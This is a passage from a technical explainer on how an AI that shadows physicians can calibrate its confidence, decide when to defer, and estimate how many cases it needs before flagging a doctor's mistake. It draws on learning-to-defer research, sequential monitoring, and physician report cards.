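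*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that invalid probabilities come from treating the human the same way as the possible answers, not from the softmax itself. The probabilities of the answers have to add up to 1, but the human's accuracy is a separate quantity that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues got valid probabilities by keeping the softmax for the answers and estimating the human's accuracy separately.

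The choice of method matters more when the system can defer to several humans. With the original softmax method, the estimate for each expert depends on the scores of all the others, so an error about one doctor can distort the estimates for the rest. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) showed in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that the one-vs-all method avoids this in theory, though they found trade-offs in practice.

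Even the repaired estimates are only calibrated on average. In Verma and Nalisnick's photograph test, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five kinds of image and 20% of the time on the other five. A system that estimated the expert's accuracy at 47.5% for every image would have an ECE of zero, but its estimates would not distinguish the images the expert was good at from the rest.

The theorem by Nalisnick and colleagues shows how fine the rejector's calibration has to be. The rejector sorts cases into groups, estimates the human's average accuracy in each group, and defers to the human when that estimate is higher than the model's confidence. It makes as few mistakes as possible if and only if no group mixes cases where the human is better with cases where the model is better. The theorem takes the human and the model as given and ignores ties.

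For example, suppose a model is 80% confident on every X-ray, and is right on 80% of children's X-rays and 80% of adults'. A radiologist is right on 95% of children's X-rays and 70% of adults', and half the X-rays are of children. A rejector that puts all X-rays in one group correctly estimates her accuracy at 82.5%, so it sends her everything, and the team is right 82.5% of the time. A rejector that separates children from adults sends her only the children's X-rays, and the team is right 87.5% of the time. Both rejectors are calibrated for the groups they use.

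The theorem doesn't require a correct probability for every patient. If the radiologist is better than the model on both wrists and ankles, the rejector can safely group them together. But the more specialised her expertise, the more complicated the boundary between her cases and the model's becomes. In the extreme case, the rejector would need nearly all of her knowledge, so it could make the diagnosis itself. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the rejector the model's output along with the case, which most learning-to-defer systems don't do. Without that output, the rejector has to infer from the case where the model is confident.

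A corollary applies when the human has information that the system lacks. Suppose the model is right about 80% of a group of patients who look identical in the records. Their physician has learned something decisive from talking to half of them, and is right about 98% of that half and 60% of the others, or 79% overall. The rejector can't distinguish the two halves, so the best it can do is give every case to the model, which is right 80% of the time. An ideal rule would send the physician only the half she has learned about and leave the rest to the model, and would be right 89% of the time.

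More data of the same kind would not close this gap. The best available rejector matches the ideal rule only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore think that when the human knows a lot that the model doesn't, combining the two judgements is more natural than choosing between them. Shadowing has an advantage here because the AI judges a decision the physician has already made, and that decision may reflect what she knows. The theorem and its corollary assume that the human and the model are each calibrated for some grouping of the cases, which is hard to check in practice.

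### Calibrated confidence that misleads the doctor

So far, the system has chosen whether the AI or the doctor decides. Often, though, the doctor makes the decision and sees the AI's confidence as advice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that calibrated confidence can leave even a rational doctor unable to make the best decisions.

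In the paper, a doctor is "rational" if raising either her own or the AI's confidence that treatment will help would never change her decision from treating to not treating. In an invented example with 200 patients, treatment is worthwhile if it is more likely than not to help.

| Doctor's confidence | AI's confidence | Patients | Helped by treatment | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 40 | 24 (60%) | Treat |
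| High | 30% | 60 | 6 (10%) | Don't treat |
| Low | 80% | 30 | 12 (40%) | Don't treat |
| High | 80% | 70 | 68 (97%) | Treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Treatment helps 30 of the 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of benefiting, and 80 of the 100 to whom it gives an 80% chance. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because treatment helps 57% of the patients she is confident about and 51% of the others. The best possible decisions would be right for 164 of the 200 patients. But to make them, she would have to treat the patients she is not confident about when the AI gives 30%, and refuse to treat them when it gives 80%. A rational doctor would not do this, so the best she can do is treat only when both she and the AI are confident, which is right for 156 patients.

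The AI's 30% is an average of 60% and 10%, and only the doctor's own confidence separates the two groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a condition that they call human-alignment. If neither the doctor nor the AI is less confident about one group of patients than about another, the outcome must be at least as likely in the first group:

P(outcome | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(outcome | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′,

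where *h* is the doctor's confidence and *b* is the AI's. When this holds, some rational way of using the advice is also the best way. If it holds only approximately, the possible loss is limited in proportion to the size of the violations.

Multicalibration is one way to achieve alignment, with the doctor's levels of confidence as the groups. In the example, the AI would first ask the doctor how confident she is and then report 60%, 10%, 40% or 97%. She could then simply treat everyone for whom it reports more than 50%. But the AI needs her opinion before it can give its own, and it needs enough past cases at each level of her confidence.

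Alignment should also make the AI easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that under perfect alignment the doctor needs only one threshold for the AI's confidence at each level of her own. With 4 levels of her confidence and 100 of the AI's, she would learn 4 thresholds, whereas without alignment she might have to learn the right decision for each of the 400 combinations.

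The evidence that alignment improves real decisions is weaker. The 2023 paper analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks, such as recognising cities in photographs and detecting sarcasm. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was best. Their AUROC was 84.7%, against 84.4% for the AI. The advantage is tiny, and the AI was also best calibrated on that task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

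In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment in which 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often.

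But the biased cards also changed what people knew, so the AI's advice may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group, which saw cards chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group, gives a cleaner test. For this group, the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence using data from 302 other participants. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and people made the best guess about 2 percentage points more often.

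## How many cases are needed before the system may conclude that a physician is wrong?

The number ranges from about 70 cases to several thousand. It depends mostly on how big a difference the system has to detect, but also on what it is trying to conclude. Call the physician in the chest pain example Dr Lee. An AI with a large collection of past cases could try to show any of these:

- Dr Lee makes more mistakes with chest pain than other physicians do.
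- Men like this patient have more heart attacks if they go home with antacids than if they stay for tests.
- Sending this man home was a mistake.

To decide whether to call for a second opinion, the AI needs the probability that sending this man home was a mistake. It can't get that probability directly from past cases, because those cases involve other patients.

### From past cases to this decision

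Dr Lee's record gives the AI a starting point. Suppose it knows for certain that she makes a mistake in 10% of her chest pain cases and that her colleagues make one in 5% of theirs. Her decision in any one of these cases is then twice as likely to be wrong as a colleague's, but it still has a 90% chance of being right.

The decision itself can be much stronger evidence of a mistake than Dr Lee's record. Suppose a choice as odd as antacids is 20 times as common among mistaken decisions as among correct ones. For a colleague, the odds of a mistake rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of 51%. For Dr Lee, they rise from 1:9 to 20:9, or 69%.

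Evidence about how the two decisions turn out is more direct, since it concerns this choice and this kind of patient. But there may be exceptions. Even if going home is worse for such men on average, it may be right for this one. So the AI has to combine two uncertainties:

P(wrong for this man) = P(worse on average) × P(wrong for him if worse on average) + P(not worse on average) × P(wrong for him if not worse on average).

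Suppose the AI assigns a 95% probability to going home being worse on average. Suppose also that going home is the wrong choice for 90% of such men if it is worse on average, and for 10% if it isn't. The probability that Dr Lee is wrong is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. More cases could raise the 95% towards 100%, but the probability that Dr Lee is wrong would never exceed 90%. Raising it further would require more information about this man or a comparison with patients who resemble him more closely.

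### Estimating an error rate

Suppose a hospital wants to know Dr Lee's error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% assurance. (Somebody also has to judge which of her decisions were mistakes, which is a problem of its own.) Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of cases that is enough whatever her true rate is. If the cases are independent, the probability that the observed rate is more than ε away from the true one is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

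n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738 cases.

This is a cautious figure. The usual approximation needs fewer cases because it takes the rate itself into account:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / ε².

Estimating a rate to within a given margin takes the most cases when the rate is 50%. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, assume this rate for a surgeon who wants to know what share of patients would fail an exercise test before heart surgery, and their rounded calculation gives 400 patients. If Dr Lee's error rate is about 10%, 139 cases are enough for a margin of 5 points. But that range, from 5% to 15%, barely separates her from her colleagues. A margin of 2 points takes 865 cases.

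A physician who has made no mistakes so far probably still has a true error rate above zero. If her error rate is p, she gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without a mistake, you can be 95% confident that her error rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 30 cases without a mistake, the limit is 10%, which doesn't rule out an error rate twice that of her colleagues if theirs is below 5%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a mistake. The same rule applies to the AI's flags. If the first 50 were all correct, up to 6% of future flags could still be false alarms.

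The approximation also shows how many cases it takes to check calibration. To confirm that judgements with 90% confidence really are right 90% of the time, give or take 3 points, you need

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 385 cases

in that confidence band alone. The 50% band would need 1,068. For error flags, the cases can take a long time to collect. If the AI gives about 90% confidence to 5 in every 1,000 decisions it watches, it has to watch 77,000 decisions to produce 385 such flags. Near a low threshold, where small errors matter more, the margin also has to be narrower. Checking a confidence of 3% to within 1 point takes 1,118 cases.

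### Comparing two decisions

To find out whether going home with antacids is worse than staying for tests, the AI has to compare two rates, each of which it only knows from a sample. Statisticians usually plan such a comparison around two kinds of mistake. With a 5% two-sided test, there is a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when the two decisions are equally good. With 80% power, there is an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the size the planner had in mind. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of cases per decision:

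n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of bad outcomes after the two decisions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.8416 from the 80% power.

| Bad outcomes after the two decisions | Cases needed per decision |
|---|---|
| 20% against 5% | 73 |
| 6% against 1% (the chest pain example) | 209 |
| 10% against 5% | 432 |
| 2% against 1% | 2,316 |

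The size of the difference matters most, because the formula divides by its square. Hickey and colleagues point out that detecting half the difference takes four times as many cases if the variability stays the same. Doubling a risk from 1% to 2% is therefore much harder to detect than doubling it from 5% to 10%. A shadowing AI will find gross mistakes with common, serious consequences long before it finds subtle ones.

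Extra cases of one decision also can't make up for too few cases of the other. Hospitals may have records of thousands of men who stayed for tests, but few physicians send such men home with antacids. Even with an exact figure for the 1%, the AI would still need records of about 177 men who went home.

The formula is only approximate for rare outcomes. Gan advises using it only when each group is expected to contain at least 5 patients with the outcome and 5 without. In the chest pain example, only about 2 of the 209 men who stayed for tests would be expected to have heart attacks, so an exact method would be safer.

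Missing outcomes further raise the number of cases needed. If the hospital never learns what happened to 20% of the patients, the system needs 432/0.8 = 540 cases instead of 432. This is likely to matter for patients who went home, since some of them will have a heart attack in another city.

Medical researchers do the same calculation when they plan trials. Hickey and colleagues describe the Arterial Revascularization Trial, which compared two ways of doing heart bypass surgery. Its planners expected 25% of patients to die within ten years after one operation and 20% after the other. To have 90% power, they needed 1,464 patients per group, and they enrolled a total of 3,102. A trial assigns patients to the two groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance. But physicians choose whom to send home, so an AI that learns from hospital records may be comparing healthier men with sicker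 ones, and adding more cases won't remove that difference.

### Updating on a few mistakes

Dr Lee is unlikely to have treated hundreds of similar men. Suppose a reviewer has checked 10 of her cases and found 3 mistakes. Her observed error rate is 30%, six times the usual 5%, but the AI shouldn't conclude that she is wrong 30% of the time.

Chance strongly affects a record of only ten cases. A physician with an error rate of 5% has a 1.2% chance of making 3 or more mistakes in 10 cases. In a hospital with 200 such physicians, about two will have a record like hers. If people only start counting after a run of bad cases, they will find records like this even more often.

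Bayesian updating combines her record with what the AI knew beforehand. The AI starts with a prior, which is a distribution over the error rates she might have. A convenient choice is the Beta(1, 19) distribution. It has an average of 5% and counts for as much as 20 earlier cases with 1 mistake. After k mistakes in n new cases, the average becomes

(1 + k) / (20 + n).

With 3 mistakes in 10 cases, the estimate is 4/30, or 13%. With 30 mistakes in 100 cases, it is 31/120, or 26%. The observed rate is 30% both times, but 10 cases move the estimate only a third of the way from its starting value of 5% to 30%, while 100 cases move it five-sixths of the way.

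After a physician makes 3 mistakes in 10 cases, there is a 95% probability that her true error rate is between about 4% and 27%. The probability that it is above 10% has risen from 14% to 67%. That is a good reason to look at more of her cases, but she may still be an ordinary physician who had bad luck.

An AI that ignores the prior will be overconfident about individual decisions. For example, suppose Dr Lee makes an unusual choice that is 20 times as common among mistakes as among correct decisions. If the AI uses 13% as Dr Lee's error rate, it will calculate a 75% probability that the decision is wrong. If it uses the unadjusted 30%, it will calculate 90%.

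The result depends on the weight given to the prior, which should reflect how much physicians' error rates really differ. If the rates are nearly the same, a prior worth 200 cases might be right, and 3 mistakes in 10 cases would raise the estimated error rate only from 5% to about 6%. If they differ a lot, the prior should count for less, so that the AI can learn faster from each physician's record.

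Bayesian updating also lets the AI act on fewer cases when it is only asking for a second opinion. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that men who go home have a 6% risk of a heart attack, and a 90% probability that their risk is 1%, the same as for men who stay. It then sees 40 men who went home, 2 of whom had heart attacks. If the risk were 1%, there would be a 6% chance of seeing at least 2 heart attacks, so the result is not significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But the result is about five times as likely if the risk is 6%, which raises the AI's probability of the higher risk from 10% to 36%. In the hospital where second opinions were scarce, the threshold for requesting one about this mistake was 20%, so the AI should request one. It should not overrule Dr Lee, which would require a probability of 75%.

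### Physician report cards

*The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) examined how much physicians differ in practice, using data on 3,642 diabetes patients of 232 American physicians. Health plans were already using report cards to judge individual physicians, sometimes to decide whether to renew their contracts. The study looked at how often patients visited the clinic or went to hospital, how much their laboratory tests cost, and how well they controlled their blood sugar.

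The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and found that differences between physicians accounted for at most 4% of the variation in any of these measures. The other 96% or more came from chance and unmeasured differences between patients. Simpler methods made the physicians look much more different. For example, the usual calculation attributed 13% of the variation in clinic visits to the physician.

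The reliability of a report card is the share of the variation between physicians' scores that reflects real differences in practice rather than chance. If physicians account for a share r of the variation between individual patients, a score based on n patients has a reliability of

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

People often treat a reliability of 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about individuals. With r = 4%, that takes 96 patients per physician, which Hofer and colleagues round to 100. With r = 1%, the figure for hospital stays, it takes 396. They could count every diabetes patient at only one site, a large health plan with its own physicians. The median primary care physician there had 29 diabetes patients, and none of the more than 250 physicians had over 85. Diabetes is one of the most common chronic diseases, so a report card for almost anything else would be based on even fewer patients.

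Like the Bayesian prior, this formula determines how far the estimate should move from the average towards the physician's own record. With r = 4%, it should move by the reliability, n/(n + 24), which is close to the n/(n + 20) given by the Beta(1, 19) prior. So a prior worth about 20 cases is realistic if mistakes vary between physicians about as much as clinic visits do. Hofer and colleagues applied this kind of correction, called shrinkage, to laboratory costs. Before the correction, the health plan seemed able to save $113 per patient a year by getting the physicians who used the most tests to behave like those who used the fewest. After it, the estimated saving was about $40.

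They also took the 10% of physicians whose patients had the worst blood sugar results in 1991 and simulated their 1992 results if each had dropped the one to three patients with the highest levels. Most would have looked better than average. About half of the improvement would have happened without dropping any patients, because extreme results tend to move back towards the average the next year. An AI that flags a physician after a bad year may therefore seem to have fixed a problem that was mostly chance.

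None of these measures counts mistakes, and narrower measures can separate physicians better. Hofer and colleagues cite research by Orav and others in which the physician accounted for up to 24% of the variation in how well patients on the heart drug digoxin were managed. With r = 24%, 13 patients would be enough for a reliability of 0.80. But physicians who followed one guideline well were no more likely to follow the others well, so the AI would have to learn each physician's record separately for each kind of case, and a single error rate for Dr Lee would not be enough.

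### Testing after every case

The sample sizes so far assume that someone fixes the number of cases in advance and looks at the result once. A shadowing AI gets a new case every few minutes, so it can test after each one instead of waiting. But if it uses an ordinary 5% test, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and even a good physician will eventually fail.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, solves this problem. Suppose the AI wants to know whether Dr Lee's error rate is 10% or 5%. It keeps a running ratio of how probable her record would be at 10% to how probable it would be at 5%. The ratio starts at 1. Each mistake multiplies it by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the AI stops and concludes that her rate is 10% if the ratio reaches

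0.80/0.05 = 16,

and stops and concludes that it is 5% if the ratio falls to

0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

Between these limits, the system continues to monitor the physician. Four mistakes in a row trigger an alarm, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, and 29 correct decisions in a row clear her. In a mixed record, about 13 correct decisions offset one mistake.

If her true rate is 10%, the test takes about 92 cases on average. If it is 5%, it takes about 80. A test with a fixed number of cases and the same error rates needs

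[(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.8416 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 149 cases.

This is much less than the 432 needed to compare two decisions because the test is one-sided and treats the 5% as already known, so only Dr Lee's cases need sampling. The saving is an average, and an unlucky sequence can run past 149. The averages also leave out how far the ratio overshoots a limit when the test stops, so the true averages are slightly higher.

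*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tried a version of the test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test adjusted for each patient's risk and raised an alert if the odds of dying within 30 days seemed to be at least twice those expected. Over 83 hospital-years, it raised 6 alerts at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified 5 cases of high mortality at two hospitals. The hospitals averaged about 280 operations a year each, far more than most physicians would have of any one kind of case.

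Wald's test stops for good once it clears a physician, so it can't detect a later decline. If it kept running, 1,000 correct decisions would give Dr Lee enough credit to cancel 78 mistakes. Hospitals therefore often use a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up the logarithms of the same factors but never lets the total fall below zero. This prevents a long good record from hiding a recent change. However, the chart never clears anyone, and every physician will set off an alarm if it runs for long enough. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but slows detection.

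### Shipman and the Bristol heart surgeons

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied these methods to the records of two British cases to see when a sequential test would have raised an alarm. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. The test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the publication of a national register of heart surgery in 1991. The Bristol data ran to 1995. The same test showed no significant deviation for a team of heart surgeons in London.

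The same test would have flagged Shipman in either 1985 or 1997, depending on which records were used and whom he was compared with. The choice of data and comparison made a 12-year difference even in one of the most extreme cases in medical history.

Even the earlier alarm, at the end of 1985, would have come after about 64 deaths. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a woman whom Shipman killed in January 1986, just after the test could have identified him. She was the 65th of the 260 people whom the public inquiry had listed as confirmed or probable victims. The alarm might still have saved almost 200 lives, but it was possible only in theory, because nobody had mortality figures for individual family doctors at the time.

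The inquiry asked a team at Imperial College London, including Best, whether monitoring all family doctors would be practical. The team drew CUSUM charts for 1,009 of them, covering 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors set off the alarm, including the murderer, Shipman. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. At the same rate, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 320 alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best concluded that such charts could work as a screening tool, to be followed by a careful investigation in several stages.

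### Thousands of comparisons

A shadowing AI would monitor many physicians and many kinds of cases at once. With 200 physicians and 50 kinds of cases, it makes 10,000 comparisons. If every physician is exactly as good as the others, a 5% test will still flag about 500 of them. (A two-sided test puts half of these flags on physicians who look unusually good. A one-sided test puts them all on physicians who look unusually bad.)

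Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 comparisons involve a physician who is worse, and that a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect each one. On average, the test will correctly flag 80 of them and falsely flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 14% of the 575 flags will be correct. An AI that reports 95% confidence because a result passed this test is therefore far too confident. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. As Gan notes, it isn't the probability that there is no real difference.

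Published hospital ratings have had this problem. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson et al., 2012) discusses HealthGrades, an American company that gave a hospital one star if its results were in the worst 5% of what chance alone would produce, and five stars if they were in the best 5%. Between 10% and 15% of hospitals got each of these ratings. Since chance alone would put 5% of hospitals in each group, between a third and a half of these ratings were probably wrong.

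The simplest correction, due to Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each of the 10,000 comparisons then has to pass a test at 0.0005%, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. The price is more cases. For a difference between 10% and 5%, with 80% power and equal numbers of cases in the two groups being compared, the requirements are:

| Level of each test | False flags in 10,000 comparisons if nobody deviates | Cases needed per group |
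|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 432 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 940 |
| 0.0005% (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 1,608 |

With Bonferroni's correction, the AI needs 3.7 times as many cases as it would for a single 5% test. Without them, it will miss most of the physicians who really are worse. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, which considers comparing several hundred heart surgeons, suggests that the correction may be too conservative for this reason.

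The AI can instead accept some false flags but limit their share, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. To limit it to 10%, the AI sorts the 10,000 *p*-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the *k*-th one is at most *k* × 10%/10,000. It finds the largest *k* that passes this check and flags that comparison and all those before it. If exactly 100 comparisons have *p*-values below 0.1%, for instance, the 100th passes, because 100 × 10%/10,000 = 0.1%. About 10 of the 100 flags should then be false.

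Limiting the false discovery rate suits error flags well because it controls how often a flag is correct, which is what calibrated confidence should express. At a rate of 10%, about 90% of flags are correct on average, but a flag that barely passed the threshold is less likely to be correct than one with a tiny *p*-value.

*Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units* shows how much the choice of correction matters with real data. Without correction, 15 units were flagged, 9 for poor performance and 6 for good. With a false discovery rate of 5%, only 7 were flagged, all for poor performance, and Bonferroni's correction was stricter still.

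The English health regulator has monitored deaths on an even larger scale than the imaginary hospital, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe in the 2012 paper. It followed about 1,200 groups of patients at each of 160 hospital organisations, which could mean nearly 200,000 CUSUM charts at a time, though it merged some of the smaller groups. The regulator's statisticians found that keeping false positives below 10% usually led to a threshold near *p* = 0.001, so they fixed it there. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Staff then checked whether a hospital's data recording or mix of patients could explain an alert. Of 85 alerts in the year from August 2007, they took up 42 with the hospital concerned. Mid Staffordshire was one of the hospitals that kept setting off alerts. It blamed the alerts on its coding of patient records until an investigation found that too many patients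 had been dying there for a long time.

An AI can also reduce the number of comparisons by testing decisions instead of physicians. If it pools the cases of all 200 physicians and compares two decisions for each of the 50 kinds of cases, Bonferroni's correction only requires a significance level of 5%/50 = 0.1%, and 940 cases per decision are enough. If each physician sees 100 cases of a given kind a year and makes the questionable decision in 5% of them, together they supply 1,000 examples of it a year, so the AI would have enough within twelve months. To show that Dr Lee makes mistakes in 10% of such cases rather than 5%, with the correction for 10,000 comparisons, it would need 1,608 of her own cases, or 16 years' worth.

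## What makes two cases similar enough to count together?

Two cases are similar enough to count together if the differences between them hardly affect which decision is right. An AI can't check this directly for a new patient, because it would need many past patients exactly like him, and there may be none. It has to choose a reference class, the group of past cases it treats as similar to the present one. This choice can greatly change its confidence.

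Suppose Dr Lee's patient is 58, has diabetes and runs marathons. Of the men his age who went home with chest pain like his, 3% had a heart attack within a month. The rate was 8% among diabetics and 1% among marathon runners. The records contain no other 58-year-old diabetic who runs marathons. All three frequencies are correct, but they can't all be his risk.

Philosophers call the question of which cases to count together the reference class problem. Jonathan Fuller favours treating a probability as a doctor's degree of belief about one patient instead of a frequency in a group. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, a reply to Fuller, argues that the problem remains on this view, because the doctor still has to decide which facts should determine the belief. Calibration has the same problem. Nalisnick and colleagues define it relative to a grouping of the cases,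 which can range from one group for everybody to a separate group for each distinct patient.

### Narrow and broad classes

The obvious way to be safe is to count only close matches, but the number of groups grows very quickly. Each yes/no feature, such as whether the patient smokes, doubles it. If telling a 10% risk from a 5% risk takes 432 cases per decision, and every group has to supply its own, the requirements are:

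| Yes/no features | Groups | Cases needed per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 432 |
| 5 | 32 | 13,824 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 442,368 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 453 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume all groups are equally common. If only 1 in 10,000 of the men sent home has a particular combination of features, the AI needs records of about 4.3 million men who were sent home to find 432 with that combination.

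A broad class has plenty of cases, but it can mix patients who need different decisions. Suppose some men with chest pain are at lower risk and others at higher risk, and that staying in hospital also does some harm through needless procedures. The table gives invented rates of bad outcomes.

| | Lower-risk men | Higher-risk men | All men, if 20% are higher-risk | All men, if 5% are higher-risk |
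|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home | 1% | 12% | 3.2% | 1.55% |
| Kept for tests | 2% | 3% | 2.2% | 2.05% |

If 20% of the men are at higher risk, an AI that puts everyone in one class will conclude that going home is worse, and it will flag a physician's decision to send lower-risk men home even though that is better for them. If only 5% are at higher risk, it will conclude that going home is better, and it will not flag a decision to send home a man whose risk quadruples as a result. More cases would make the AI more certain of the average but wouldn't correct either error.

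The best class is often somewhere between the narrowest and the broadest. Say the AI has 50 close matches for a patient, whose true risk is 5%, and 5,000 looser matches, whose true risk is 7%. The estimate from the close matches is typically off by about 3 percentage points because of chance. The estimate from the looser matches is typically off by about 2 points, nearly all of it because they are different patients. So the broader class gives the better estimate until the AI has about 115 close matches. But the AI can't tell a 5% risk from a 7% risk with 50 cases, so it doesn't know how much error the broader class introduces.

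### Learning a pattern instead of counting matches

Most AI systems learn a pattern from all the cases instead of counting exact matches, so they can make a prediction even for a combination of features they have never seen. A simple model might multiply the odds of a heart attack by a fixed factor for each of the ten features that a patient has. This requires estimating only 11 numbers, a starting value and one factor per feature, instead of 1,024 separate risks. Every smoker in the records helps to estimate the effect of smoking, whatever their other features are.

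This works if smoking has about the same effect in every group. If the effect depends on the other features, the model needs more numbers, such as 45 more to allow for every pair of features. More complicated patterns therefore take more data to learn, including patterns in a physician's mistakes. An AI could learn fairly quickly that a physician misses heart attacks in patients under 40, but it would take much longer to learn that she misses them only in young women with diabetes who come in at night.

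*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the amount of data that learning to defer requires. It separates cases with a recorded human decision from cases where only the correct answer is known. The model that makes the AI's predictions can learn from both kinds, but the rejector, which decides when to defer, needs recorded decisions because it also has to learn where the human goes wrong.

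If designers train the two parts separately, the model can use the cases without a recorded decision, which are usually more plentiful. If they train the parts together, they can use only the cases with one. Either way, getting within ε of the lowest achievable error rate takes a number of recorded decisions of the order of

log(1/ε) / ε².

The bound leaves out constants, so a hospital can't use it to calculate how many cases to collect, but it shows how fast the requirement grows. Getting within 1 percentage point takes about 4.7 times as many recorded decisions as getting within 2. This comparison assumes that the best possible model is among those the system can learn.

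Choosing which cases to ask about can greatly reduce the number of human decisions needed. For example, a physician might be right about every patient up to a certain age and wrong about everyone older, with 64 possible cut-off ages. Asking her about a patient in the middle of the range rules out half of the possible cut-offs, so six well-chosen patients are enough to find the right one. Charusaie and colleagues use a similar method. They keep every description of the human's mistakes that fits the answers so far, and ask only about cases where those descriptions give different predictions.

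The number of decisions needed then falls to the order of log(1/ε), so halving the error from 2 points to 1 takes only about a fifth more decisions. But the proof assumes that the system can learn the human's mistakes exactly, and that some division of the work would produce no mistakes. Physicians are less predictable than that. A shadowing AI also can't choose which patients come to the hospital, so someone would have to test the physician on old cases.

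Good physicians are harder to learn about because they make few mistakes. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proved a bound that depends on the number of mistakes the expert makes as well as the number of cases. If a physician is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 of her cases contain only about 50 mistakes to learn from.

Mozannar and Sontag also tested how much the training method matters when data are scarce. Their system sorted small photographs into ten kinds, with help from a simulated expert who was always right about five kinds and guessed on the rest. When a single network learned both to classify and to defer from 2,000 training images, the system and expert together were right 70.12% of the time. A baseline that trained two separate networks and compared their confidence reached 62.33%. With the full 50,000 images, the single network's advantage averaged about 1 percentage point across experts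 of varying ability.

In a similar test in 2022, Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training did better when most images had no recorded expert answer. Separate training could use all the images that joint training had to leave out. This is compatible with the 2020 result, because every image in that test came with an expert answer, so separate training had no extra data to use.

Another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests used answers from real people, but for only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict which images a person would get wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing answers for 50,000 more images. The resulting system was right 96.29% of the time, compared with 95.09% for the confidence baseline and 95.22% for the people alone. These are early results with small image classifiers, and a physician's mistakes are probably much harder to predict than those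 of an expert who knows five kinds of picture.

A system can also keep the number of groups small by grouping cases only by the model's confidence. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, did this with language models, using the number of sampled answers that agreed as the confidence level. Their system learns how accurate each level is from expert reviews as it runs. It gets no feedback on answers it doesn't send for review, so it starts with pessimistic estimates and sends more cases. When every level is clearly above or below the threshold for deferring, the loss from learning grows in proportion to the number of levels, so learning ten levels causes much less loss than learning 1,024 groups. But Saketos and colleagues measure this loss against the best policy that uses the same levels, so it leaves out the harm from treating an easy case and a hard case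 alike because the model is equally confident about both.

When two models group patients differently, reviewers can test them on the decisions where they disagree. Suppose both models seem well calibrated, but one gives each of 400 past decisions a 5% chance of being wrong and the other gives each a 30% chance. If reviewers find that 110 of the 400 (27.5%) were wrong, the first model is badly off for this group, and its designers can correct it. Repeating this process removes large disagreements about large groups, but it can't settle which model is right about one unusual patient.

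### Why no method can guarantee the right probability for each patient

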